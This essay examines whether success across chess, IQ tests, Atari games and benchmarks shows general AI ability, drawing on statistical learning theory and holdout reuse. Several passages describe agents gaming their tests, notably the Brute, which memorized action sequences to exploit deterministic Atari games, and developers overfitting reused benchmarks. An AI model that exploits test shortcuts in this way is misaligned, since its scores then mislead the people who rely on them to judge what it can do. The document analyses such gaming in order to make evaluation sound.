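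*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested newer models in 32 games each against eight chess engines. It fitted the results to the ratings of Lichess, a chess site where new players start at 1500. Its figures from October 2026 are the latest that compare leading models with people. The table also gives ratings for Stockfish when it is limited to a set number of positions per move.

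| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a small chess-trained language model | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions | 2597 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions | 2085 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Each rating is based on only 32 games and could easily be wrong by a hundred points, so the order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain, but both are clearly weaker than the specialists. Gemini's expected score against the median grandmaster is about 5%. Stockfish examines 3,000 positions in a few thousandths of a second on an ordinary computer, and it gets much stronger with more time. Sol often cost more than 15 dollars a game.

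Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by joining a general language model with 3 billion parameters to a chess network with 240 million, and taught the language model to read the chess network's internal signals. They then trained QUEEN on hundreds of thousands of positions, using Stockfish to check its moves. QUEEN is about a thousandth of the size of the leading models, and its expected score against Sol is 97%.

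Early in training the combination had a rating of 1782. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the chess network with a written description of the board containing the same information, the rating fell to 514, the rating they give a model that lost every game. QUEEN doesn't simply copy the chess network, since it chose a different move in 538 of 1,000 positions that had several good ones. But it could hardly play without the network at that stage, so its high rating is almost no evidence of its ability at other tasks.

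QUEEN can also explain its moves, which Deep Blue could not. Bhaskar and colleagues asked Sol to grade explanations by QUEEN, Gemini and Sol itself from 1 to 5 on how well they used chess concepts. QUEEN averaged 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and Sol 3.61. Sol's lead over Gemini may not mean much because it graded its own work, but Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN, which was the best player of the three but the worst at describing the ideas behind its moves. In his list, Newell had treated playing well and understanding the game as parts of one ability, as they mostly are in people.

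No comparable human-scale ratings exist for the models released in autumn 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 language models with each other on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first at chess with a rating of 1648, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 1437. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so the ratings measure only how strong the models are relative to each other. The gap between the top two means Carbon should score about 77% against Astra.

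The same models also played nine other games, including checkers, poker, a bargaining game and a word game for teams. Specialized programs are far ahead in several of these. Victor Allis worked out a forced win for the first player in Four in a Row in 1988, and computers have played heads-up poker at a superhuman level for years. But each of those programs plays one game, whereas a single language model can play all ten. AlphaZero's networks lacked this breadth. The results are weaker evidence of transfer, because all ten games were familiar and developers could have trained their models on any of them.

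## Can narrow methods cover many tasks? IQ tests and Atari games

Chess is a single task, so it can't show whether writing a special solver for each task becomes impractical once a suite is broad enough. IQ tests and Atari video games are better evidence because both contain varied tasks that people find challenging, and researchers have spent decades building programs for them. The main questions in each case are how much work one more task required and whether people or computers did it.

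### ANALOGY

A geometric-analogy question shows some line drawings and asks "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, chose these questions partly because many people thought that solving them took considerable intelligence. His program, ANALOGY, worked as follows:

1. A person typed in each figure as a list of lines and arcs with their coordinates.
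2. The program split each figure into separate objects.
3. It worked out how the objects were related, for example that one was inside or above another, and whether one was a rotated, resized or reflected copy of another.
4. It wrote rules for turning A into B, which stated the objects to remove, add or rearrange.
5. It weakened each rule just enough to turn C into one of the answer figures as well.
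6. It chose the answer whose rule had lost the least detail.

In one of Evans's examples, figure A is a triangle with a rectangle inside it and a dot above it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C has a Z inside another shape, with a dot above. ANALOGY rejected two of the five answers because they have the wrong number of objects. Of the other three, only the one with the Z to the left of the shape fits the whole rule, "remove the dot and move the inner object to the left of the outer one". The other two fit only vaguer versions of the rule. ANALOGY chose the answer that fits the whole rule, and so did everyone Evans asked.

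Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions on a test where the median score was 17 for ninth-graders and 20 for twelfth-graders, but he hadn't given it a complete test. The part that compared rules used no geometry, so it might have worked on other subjects if someone had written suitable descriptions. ANALOGY itself could answer only one kind of question, although Evans believed it was the largest program anyone had written in LISP, the main programming language of early AI.

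### An average IQ from 960 lines

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) attempted whole tests with a much smaller program. It had about 960 lines of code and, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), a list of 25,143 words. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a method for that type. For example, "which" together with "number" or "series" indicated a number sequence. Sanghi and Dowe described methods for most of the common types but had programmed only two.

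| Question type | Method | Programmed by 2003? |
|---|---|---|
| Next number or letter in a sequence | Check for common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount, and continue the one that fits | Yes |
| Missing number in the middle | Guess it from the same patterns, then check the whole sequence | No |
| Letters that complete several words | Try every possibility in the word list | Mostly |
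| Grid of numbers | Look for equal row totals or a calculation that links the columns | No |
| Directions | Convert turns to angles and calculate the distance | No |
| Comparisons, such as "A is taller than B" | Combine the statements into one ranking | No |
| Letter codes | Find the calculation that links letters to numbers | No |
| Odd one out | Search lists of words by category | No |
| Pictures | None that worked with typed input | No |

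Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the program could handle sequences with a number missing from the middle, but according to the 2003 paper, Sanghi and Dowe had not yet added that question type.

A typical word question asks for two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara". The program can find "de" by trying pairs of letters until all three results are in its word list, without knowing what a charade is.

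| Test | Program's score | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| Norwegian test | 60 | 100 |

The average of all twelve scores is 96.27. Two features of the method helped the program. If it couldn't attempt a question with $n$ possible answers, it received $1/n$ of a mark, the average result of guessing. Someone also retyped most of the questions in a format the program could read, doing part of the work that a human test-taker would have to do.

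The program did well on tests that relied on mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe expected it to fail any test with unfamiliar types of question because it would not recognize them, whereas a person would almost always understand most of the questions. So an average score meant less for the program than it would for a person.

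### Could a better IQ test keep such programs out?

The psychologist Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to construct a new battery of tests that would give a computer a real IQ score. At the first level of his challenge, programmers could give the computer data and methods for organizing it after the fact. At the second, they had to supply all the methods beforehand. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that Sanghi's program had already come close to the second level by passing some tests that were new to it. This was possible because new IQ tests mostly reuse old types of question.

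Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that Detterman's colleagues could find tests on which an average person would beat the program. But someone would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to look for harder tests. They compared this with the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test can separate people from current machines without measuring intelligence.

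Defining difficulty mathematically didn't help either. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo designed the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles graded by roughly the length of the shortest program that generates each sequence. People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their IQ test scores, but Sanghi's program scored slightly better than people on the C-test. The puzzles varied in difficulty but were all of one kind, so a small set of methods was enough.

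By the mid-2010s, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had found about thirty programs that took intelligence tests, half of them published since 2011. The tests included number series, verbal analogies and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Very few programs could handle more than one kind of test. One exception, gErl, learned to solve Raven's matrices, odd-one-out problems and letter series. Most of the others had part or all of the solution built in.

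The survey recommends replacing fixed lists of questions with programs that generate new ones, including new types made by combining old types. This would make the big switch between specialized solvers much harder to build, because developers couldn't list the question types in advance.

Questions that require everyday knowledge seem to have been harder to automate than number series. MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that an AI system had matched a four-year-old's score on an IQ test, twelve years after Sanghi's program averaged 96 on tests mostly for adults.

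### Fifty-seven Atari games

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program receives the screen image and its score, and chooses from 18 joystick actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using these games: they are varied, they are interesting and challenging for people, and their designers were not AI researchers who might have favoured a particular method.

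Researchers commonly use 57 of the games and convert each score to a human-normalized score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}$$

A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1, or 100%, matches the human baseline.

As with the big switch, an average could hide complete failures. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared their agent, Agent57, with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. MuZero had the higher average, 5,662% to Agent57's 4,766%, but it beat the human baseline on only 51 games and did no better than random play on Venture. Its score of 27,469% on Beam Rider raised its average far more than the failure on Venture lowered it, whereas even perfect play on Skiing scores only about 108%. Badia and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores after capping each game at 100%. MuZero then scored 89.9% and Agent57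 scored 100%, because Agent57 beat the baseline on all 57 games, the first learning agent to do so.

The baseline was not very demanding, since it came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) questions whether comparisons with such a baseline show superhuman play, and Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate what people can do.

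### How Agent57 adapted to each game

Agent57 used the same program and settings for every game but trained a new neural network for each one. A single method was hard to find for two reasons. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, so the agent has to explore without feedback from the score. In Skiing, the score comes only at the end, so the agent has to work out that it lost time because it missed a gate much earlier.

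For exploration, the agent gave itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its total reward at each step was

$$r = r^{\text{game}} + \beta\, r^{\text{novelty}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how much novelty counts. A second number, the discount factor $\gamma$, determines how much the agent cares about the future, because a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.004% of its value. When $\gamma$ is 0.9999, it is worth about 90%.

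No single pair of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ values suits every game. An earlier agent could beat the human baseline on Skiing with $\gamma = 0.9999$, but that value made its learning unstable on other games. Agent57 therefore learned 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A controller chose one for each round of the game, and increasingly chose those that had recently scored well. On Skiing it soon settled on a high $\gamma$. Badia and colleagues describe this as specializing to the game being learned. With earlier agents, researchers would have had to find such settings by hand.

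The training took a lot of computing. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames (screen images), but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Later methods needed far fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 on Alien after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion, while a newer agent, MEME, scored 41,000 after only 200 million.

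### One shortcut for many games

In the original software, an Atari game always plays out the same way if it receives the same actions from the same starting point. An agent can therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of actions instead of learning to react to what is on the screen. Some of Machado's co-authors had built an agent called the Brute to exploit this. It repeated the best sequence it had found so far and occasionally tried a random change. In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games.

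Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence that changes action twenty times would run exactly as planned only about 0.3% of the time. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural-network agent that DeepMind published in 2015.

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
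|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed while DQN's hardly changed, so DQN had learned something more robust than a list of moves. The Brute's earlier success also undermines the argument from breadth, which rests on the assumption that different tasks need different shortcuts. Here a single shortcut worked on most of the suite because all the games were deterministic, a flaw that adding another fifty such games would not have removed.

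In 2011, before the Atari suite existed, Shimon Whiteson and colleagues warned of a related problem they called environment over-fitting. Researchers who train and test agents in the same environment tend to adjust the learning method to suit it, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere. They proposed generating many environments from one source, tuning the method on some of them, and testing it on others. Bellemare and colleagues did something similar by choosing their settings on a few games and testing on the rest, but Machado and colleagues found that later researchers often tuned on the whole suite, or even separately for each game.

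Later experiments showed how narrow the trained agents could be. In 2018 Jesse Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN on variants of the games it had trained on, and it often did badly even when the changes were small. The same year, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. Even after training on 16,000 levels, their agents played those levels better than new ones.

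### One network for hundreds of tasks

In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Scott Reed and colleagues trained it to imitate recorded examples from 604 control tasks, along with text and images. It reached at least half the expert score on about 450 of the control tasks.

Gato still depended on specialists, since many of its training examples came from agents that had each learned one task. Its size doesn't show that it had found a general method either, because its 1.2 billion or so parameters would be enough for 604 separate DQN networks, one for each task, at about 1.7 million parameters each. Reed and colleagues tested generality more directly by withholding a few tasks and then training Gato briefly on each. Its earlier training helped with some of them but not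 with the Atari game Boxing.

Evidence of transfer between games has since improved. In 2024 DeepMind described SIMA, an agent that follows typed instructions in commercial 3D games. When trained on eight of its nine games, SIMA did nearly as well in the ninth, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. But many of the instructions, such as turning left or climbing a ladder, took about ten seconds to carry out and required skills that are similar in most 3D games. SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses Google's Gemini model and can follow instructions in some games that it never practised. Gemini may have learned about similar games from text and video, so SIMA 2's success doesn't show that it could learn a completely unfamiliar game.

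### What one more task cost

The systems differ most in what their makers had to do to add a task.

| System | Tasks covered | What one more task needed |
|---|---|---|
| ANALOGY | 1 question type | A new program, or at least new ways of describing questions |
| Sanghi and Dowe's program | 2 question types | New hand-written methods |
| Agent57 | 57 games | A new network and billions of frames of practice |
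| Gato | 604 control tasks | Recorded examples and more training |

For the IQ programs, people worked on each type of question separately, so the work grew at least in proportion to the number of types. It still took little effort. Sanghi and Dowe covered two types in a quarter of a semester and had plausible methods for several others, so a few more student projects might have covered most of an ordinary IQ test. The variety within some types stopped them, especially in those that needed pictures or general knowledge. This partly supports the defenders of breadth, but the variety that mattered was within single types, and adding more types of number puzzle would have made little difference.

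For Atari, researchers did most of their work once for all the games, while the computing grew with their number. At 90 billion frames each, 57 games come to about 5 trillion frames, or 2,700 years of play. The researchers still put some effort into particular games. Badia and colleagues concentrated on ten difficult ones, and lengthened the sequences from which the agent learned partly because this helped on Solaris. But the same changes maintained or improved results on other games, which suggests that they were not specific to a few.

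Testing on many games did push Atari researchers towards a general method, as defenders of broad benchmarks would predict. But as with AlphaZero, each trained network was narrow. Since the same settings worked on all 57 games, they would probably work on another Atari game after a new round of training, whereas a network trained only on Alien would still be almost useless at the new game.

Neither suite was broad enough to make specialized solutions impractical. Training a separate network for each of the 57 Atari games was practical because a computer could play every game billions of times, restart it at will, and get an exact score. Few companies could train an agent this way to manage a construction project, since each attempt might take years and nobody could restart it from the same point. For tasks like that, building separate solvers could become impractical after only a handful,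 unless someone builds good simulations or collects enough records of how people did the work.

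## What success on known tasks proves about tasks not yet seen

Fifty-seven Atari games were too few to make separate solvers impractical. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how success on some examples carries over to others, gives a way to calculate how many tasks would have been enough. The number depends on the length of the successful program, and the calculation applies only if the tasks are a random sample.

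### The Occam bound

Suppose testers draw $n$ tasks independently from a distribution, which assigns every possible task a probability of turning up. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every program with a description length of $L$ bits that solves all $n$ tasks fails on at most a share

$$\varepsilon = \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

of the distribution. Here $\delta$ is the risk, which the testers choose, that an unlucky draw misleads them.

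The name comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Anselm Blumer and three colleagues put the principle in mathematical form in *Occam's razor* (1987), where they showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits any set of observations is also an efficient method for learning to predict new ones. The proof of the bound takes four steps:

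1. Call a program bad if it fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. A bad program solves one randomly drawn task with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$.
2. The draws are independent, so a bad program solves all $n$ tasks with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
3. There are at most $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits. The chance that *any* bad one solves all the tasks is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most $2^L e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
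4. Setting $2^L e^{-\varepsilon n}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

Adding one bit to $L$ is enough to cover shorter programs as well. Juba and Basich (2015) do this in their university course notes, *Lecture 6*.

A program of 8,000 bits is about 1,000 characters of code, less than a page. With $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is $5{,}545 + 3 = 5{,}548$.

| Tasks solved | Bound on the failure rate |
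|---|---|
| 57 | 97, or 9,700% |
| 10,000 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55% |

A bound of 9,700% on the failure rate gives no information, because no failure rate can exceed 100%. An 8,000-bit program has about 140 bits for each of 57 tasks, which may be enough to store a separate trick for each one. With 100,000 tasks, it has only 0.08 bits for each, too few to record even a yes or no, so it can succeed only by using something the tasks have in common.

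A table of stored answers never reaches this point, because the table grows with the number of tasks. If each entry takes 20 bits, the bound stays at about 14 no matter how many tasks there are. In their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani also don't expect a table of the examples to predict anything.

### Developers who have seen the tasks

The bound holds even if the developers studied every task before they wrote the program, because the version in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies to "all functions" in a given class at once. Step 3 of the proof counts every program the developers could have written, so it doesn't matter which one they chose or how they found it.

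Chollet argues that developers can build the solutions to known tasks into a system. They can, but only if the solutions fit in the program. A short program that solves a very large random sample of tasks has no room for many separate solutions, which partly answers his argument.

Letting developers see the tasks still weakens the guarantee considerably. If they had finished the program before the tasks were drawn, there would be only one program to consider instead of $2^L$, and the term $L \ln 2$ would disappear. Solving all 57 tasks would then limit the failure rate to about 3/57, or 5.3%. For an 8,000-bit program, this is a slightly lower limit than the one from solving 100,000 tasks that the developers could have seen.

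The testers also have to choose the programming language before they draw the tasks. Otherwise the developers could invent a language in which a single bit stands for the whole list of answers. The program has to work without outside help, as in the argument about lookup tables.

Few systems solve everything, and mistakes make the guarantee weaker. For a program that fails on some of the sample, the simplest version of the bound limits how much worse it can do on the whole distribution:

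$$\text{failure rate on the distribution} \le \text{failure rate on the sample} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the 8,000-bit program and 100,000 tasks, the added term is about 17 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 1.1 million tasks. More refined bounds are tighter when the program makes few mistakes.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that short programs generalize because there are few of them, not because they are simple. He imagines numbering all possible programs and allowing only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no greater than the number of tasks. Most of the allowed programs are extremely long, since the program's number already has 2,185 digits when $m = 5$. But with 100,000 tasks, only 9,592 programs are allowed, one for each prime below 100,000. If one of them solved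 100,000 random tasks, its failure rate on new tasks drawn the same way would very probably be below 0.02%. However, such an arbitrary set is unlikely to contain a program that solves them.

Shalizi's example matters for the argument about breadth because it separates the number of options developers had from the length of the program they chose. The bound is tighter when developers had fewer options, whatever those options were. A program's length therefore doesn't establish whether it is intelligent or a collection of shortcuts.

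### Which tasks the guarantee covers

Kearns and Vazirani measure a program's errors on the same distribution that its examples came from, so the Occam bound, like the inference from held-out tasks, gives no guarantee about tasks from any other distribution. Adding more tasks of the same kinds strengthens the guarantee but doesn't extend it to new kinds.

People usually assemble a benchmark suite by hand, choosing tasks that are interesting, available and easy to grade. The 57 Atari games weren't a random sample of challenging tasks, or even of video games, so the theorem gives no guarantee about games outside the suite.

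Testers can sometimes draw a random sample of tasks. If an employer listed every job its staff did last year and picked 10,000 at random, the guarantee would cover last year's jobs. It would cover next year's only to the extent that they resembled last year's. Testers can also write a program that generates tasks, as OpenAI did for the levels of CoinRun, but then the guarantee covers only tasks that program can generate.

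Even for tasks from the same distribution, the guarantee covers only average performance, which can hide complete failures, as MuZero's average did on the Atari games. If long projects made up 4% of the tasks, a program with a failure rate of 5.5% could fail at all of them, so a tester who cares about long projects has to sample them separately.

Independent test questions are also harder to get than they seem. Testers who reword 57 questions to make 100,000 don't have 100,000 independent draws, and a program with 57 tricks may solve them all. Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis, who defend the usefulness of these theorems in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, describe the setting as constrained, with independent samples from a single distribution and no errors in the answers.

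### Using the same test again

Researchers usually avoid the $L \ln 2$ term by testing on held-out examples. This works if the finished program doesn't depend on those examples. But researchers often test a program, change it in response to the score, and test it again on the same examples, so the program gradually comes to depend on them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger with made-up data in which there was nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as its attributes and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss. No method could predict the labels of new examples more than half the time. They then imitated an analyst who:

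1. used half of the examples for training and held out the rest;
2. looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the training half;
3. kept those that showed the same relation in the held-out half;
4. combined the 500 strongest into a single classifier;
5. measured its accuracy on the held-out half.

The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each attribute had a tiny chance correlation with the labels. By checking attributes against the held-out half, the analyst selected those whose chance correlations occurred in both halves, and together these made the classifier appear skilled.

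Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out examples. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the training and held-out examples give similar values, Thresholdout confirms only that they are similar. If they differ, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the false result, and the analyst could still find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes really were related to the label.

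They also analyse reuse in terms of description length, with the same kind of counting as in the Occam bound. If everything the developers learned from the test fits in $k$ bits, they could have ended up with at most $2^k$ different programs, so $k$ takes the place of $L$. For example, a suite of 57 pass-or-fail tasks has 58 possible scores, so developers learn up to about 6 bits from each reported score. After 14 reports, even if a program solves all 57 tasks, the bound on its failure rate on new tasks is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. With 10,000 tasks, the bound is only about 1.3% after 14 reports and about 9% after 100.

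These figures are worst cases, because most developers don't extract every available bit from a score. Testers can also release less information. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, mentions a method by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that keeps a competition's ranking accurate despite repeated entries by revealing the accuracy of only some of the submitted models.

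In the theoretical worst case, heavy reuse can make a benchmark's scores unreliable. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) compares two ways of testing $t$ models on $N$ examples. If researchers design all the models before testing any, the largest error in the measured scores grows only like $\sqrt{\log(t)/N}$. If they use earlier scores to design later models, it can grow like $\sqrt{t/N}$, which could make the test useless once there are more models than examples. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and most researchers test their systems on the same 50,000 of its images.

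Reusing a test set seems to inflate scores much less than it could in the worst case, though ImageNet systems did score lower when researchers tested them on new photographs. Arora and Zhang wanted a way to estimate this inflation without collecting new images.

### What a large network's developers put into it

The obvious way to apply the Occam bound to a neural network is to count the bits in its parameters. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has $L = 16$ trillion. For the bound to limit its failure rate to 5%, testers would need about 220 trillion tasks, which would take 7 million years at one task a second. With far fewer tasks, the limit can exceed 100%, but the network may still do well on new tasks because the bound only limits how badly it can do.

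Arora and Zhang argue that counting a network's parameters greatly overstates how much its developers could have fitted it to the test. They instead use the network's description length, which is the number of bits the developers would need to send a referee so that he could reproduce their result from the public training data. The imagined referee, named after Rip van Winkle, knows everything that was known about mathematics and machine learning when the test examples were created, but nothing discovered since.

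The developers need to send only the training recipe, not the parameters. Training starts from random numbers, so the referee would get very different parameters from the developers but a similar score. He would understand "Train with momentum 0.9", because that technique is older than the test. The developers would have to explain "Use Batch Normalization", which takes about 100 bits, since that technique came later and might have become popular because it improves scores on ImageNet.

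Arora and Zhang wrote out such recipes for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, two well-known image-recognition networks, and counted the bits. For their lowest count, they assumed that written English carries 1 bit per character and that the referee knows the recipe for AlexNet, an influential 2012 network designed on an earlier version of the data. For their highest, they allowed 10 bits per word and didn't assume that the referee knows AlexNet. A network makes an error when the correct category isn't among its five best guesses.

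| Network | Error on the test images | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits, error at most 7.39% | 1,032 bits, error at most 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits, error at most 8.08% | 980 bits, error at most 10.35% |

The error limits hold with 95% confidence for new images from the same source. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, or 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each, so the original method would have given no useful limit. Arora and Zhang estimate that years of competition on the same 50,000 images could have hidden only a few percentage points of error.

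Their estimate depends on judgements about what the referee would know and how briefly one could explain the rest to him. The conclusion doesn't require a very precise count, because even the highest count gives a useful limit. As with any such bound, this limit applies to photographs like those in ImageNet, not to vision in general.

The method is harder to apply to language models, because their training data isn't a fixed, public set that predates the test. Text collected after the suite came out may be contaminated with test material. The referee can't have that text without its bits being counted, and counting them would make the bound useless again.

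But if the developers finished a model before the testers wrote the suite, the referee already knows the whole model, so its trillion parameters add no bits and only later additions count. Suppose the developers then write a 1,000-character prompt to help the model with the suite. At 1 bit per character, the prompt adds 1,000 bits, so if the model solves 10,000 randomly drawn tasks, its failure rate is probably at most 7%. The strength of the conclusion depends on how much information about the tasks could have reached the system, which may have little to do with the system's size.

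### No system is good at everything

The No Free Lunch theorem shows why a claim of generality has to specify a range of tasks. Suppose that a program knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and must guess the answer to a third. Whatever rule the program follows, its guess is right for exactly four of the eight possible answer keys. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. Averaged over every conceivable problem, no method of prediction beats guessing, so no system can have an ability that covers every conceivable task. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues in reply that the problems people care about share a lot of structure. Almost all possible long sequences of data are patternless, meaning that no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it, but such sequences are extremely uncommon in practice.

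The Occam bound is consistent with the theorem because it applies only after a program has succeeded. If the answers to 100,000 yes-or-no questions were random, the chance that even one 8,000-bit program would get them all right is at most one in $2^{92{,}000}$. A short program that does get them right has therefore found a pattern. But developers can't tell from theory in advance whether a short program will be good enough. Sterkenburg makes this point in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), arguing that a simpler class of programs has better guarantees, but that it takes prior knowledge to judge whether the class suits the problem.

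### How broad is broad enough

Mathematically, success on a large random sample of tasks is strong evidence of ability across the range the sample came from, as defenders of breadth claim. The sample must be large relative to the amount of information that developers could have fitted to the tasks. To be confident that the failure rate is below 5%, testers need about 14 tasks for every bit of that information.

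Under these conditions, narrow systems rarely pass. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 systems are general and that 90 of those pass, and suppose that every system is an 8,000-bit program. A system counts as narrow if it fails on more than 5.6% of the range. With 100,000 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, at most 50 narrow systems pass on average, so at least about 64% of the systems that pass are general. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 barely changes the bound on the failure rate, but it lowers the average number of narrow systems that pass to at most one and raises the minimum share of general systems to about 99%.

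The theorem doesn't justify inferring success on a fifty-first subject from success on fifty hand-picked ones. Someone can still argue that the subjects are similar enough for success to carry over, but that judgement about the subjects needs its own evidence.

To support a claim about new *kinds* of task, testers would have to draw kinds of task at random, and $n$ would be the number of kinds instead of the number of questions. If the developers knew the kinds beforehand, even an 8,000-bit system would have to master more than 100,000 of them to bring the limit down to 5%. If neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for the kinds, mastering 60 would be enough, whatever the size of the system. This gives Chollet's developer-aware generalization a large statistical advantage over mastery of a published suite. In practice, however, nobody has a list of all the kinds of task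 from which to draw the 60.

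## Why benchmarks keep saturating: preparation or growing ability

Nobody can draw kinds of task at random, so evidence about preparation has to come from the benchmarks people use. AI systems have saturated many of these, often within a year or two. Developers may have become better at preparing systems for tests, or the systems may have become more able, and we can't tell which from rising scores alone.

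### Scores that reach the ceiling

GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, came out in 2018. Researchers estimated human performance at 87.1 out of 100, and systems passed that score in mid-2019. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019 with a human score of 89.8, which systems passed in January 2021.

Programming and mathematics benchmarks have followed the same course.

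| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing reported faults in real software | 74.9% (August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026), 93.9% (April 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer programming tasks | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The first two figures for SWE-bench Verified come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reported the third for its Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the SWE-bench Pro scores. The technology publication QbitAI reported the FrontierMath scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GLUE and Tier 4 each lasted a little over a year, although Tier 4 is far harder.

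Part of such a rise can come from changes in measurement rather than preparation or ability. The 5% on Tier 4 was for the original 50 problems, and the 97.6% was for a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, also tests models on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that upgrading its harness, software environments and length limits in February 2026 significantly raised the scores of the models it retested.

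### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the properties that make a benchmark saturate. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly from the reports that large AI companies publish with their models, and calculated an index for each:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and $SE$ is the estimated uncertainty in the difference between them, which is smaller for tests with more questions. If the top five scores are very close, $S$ is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if $S$ was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were.

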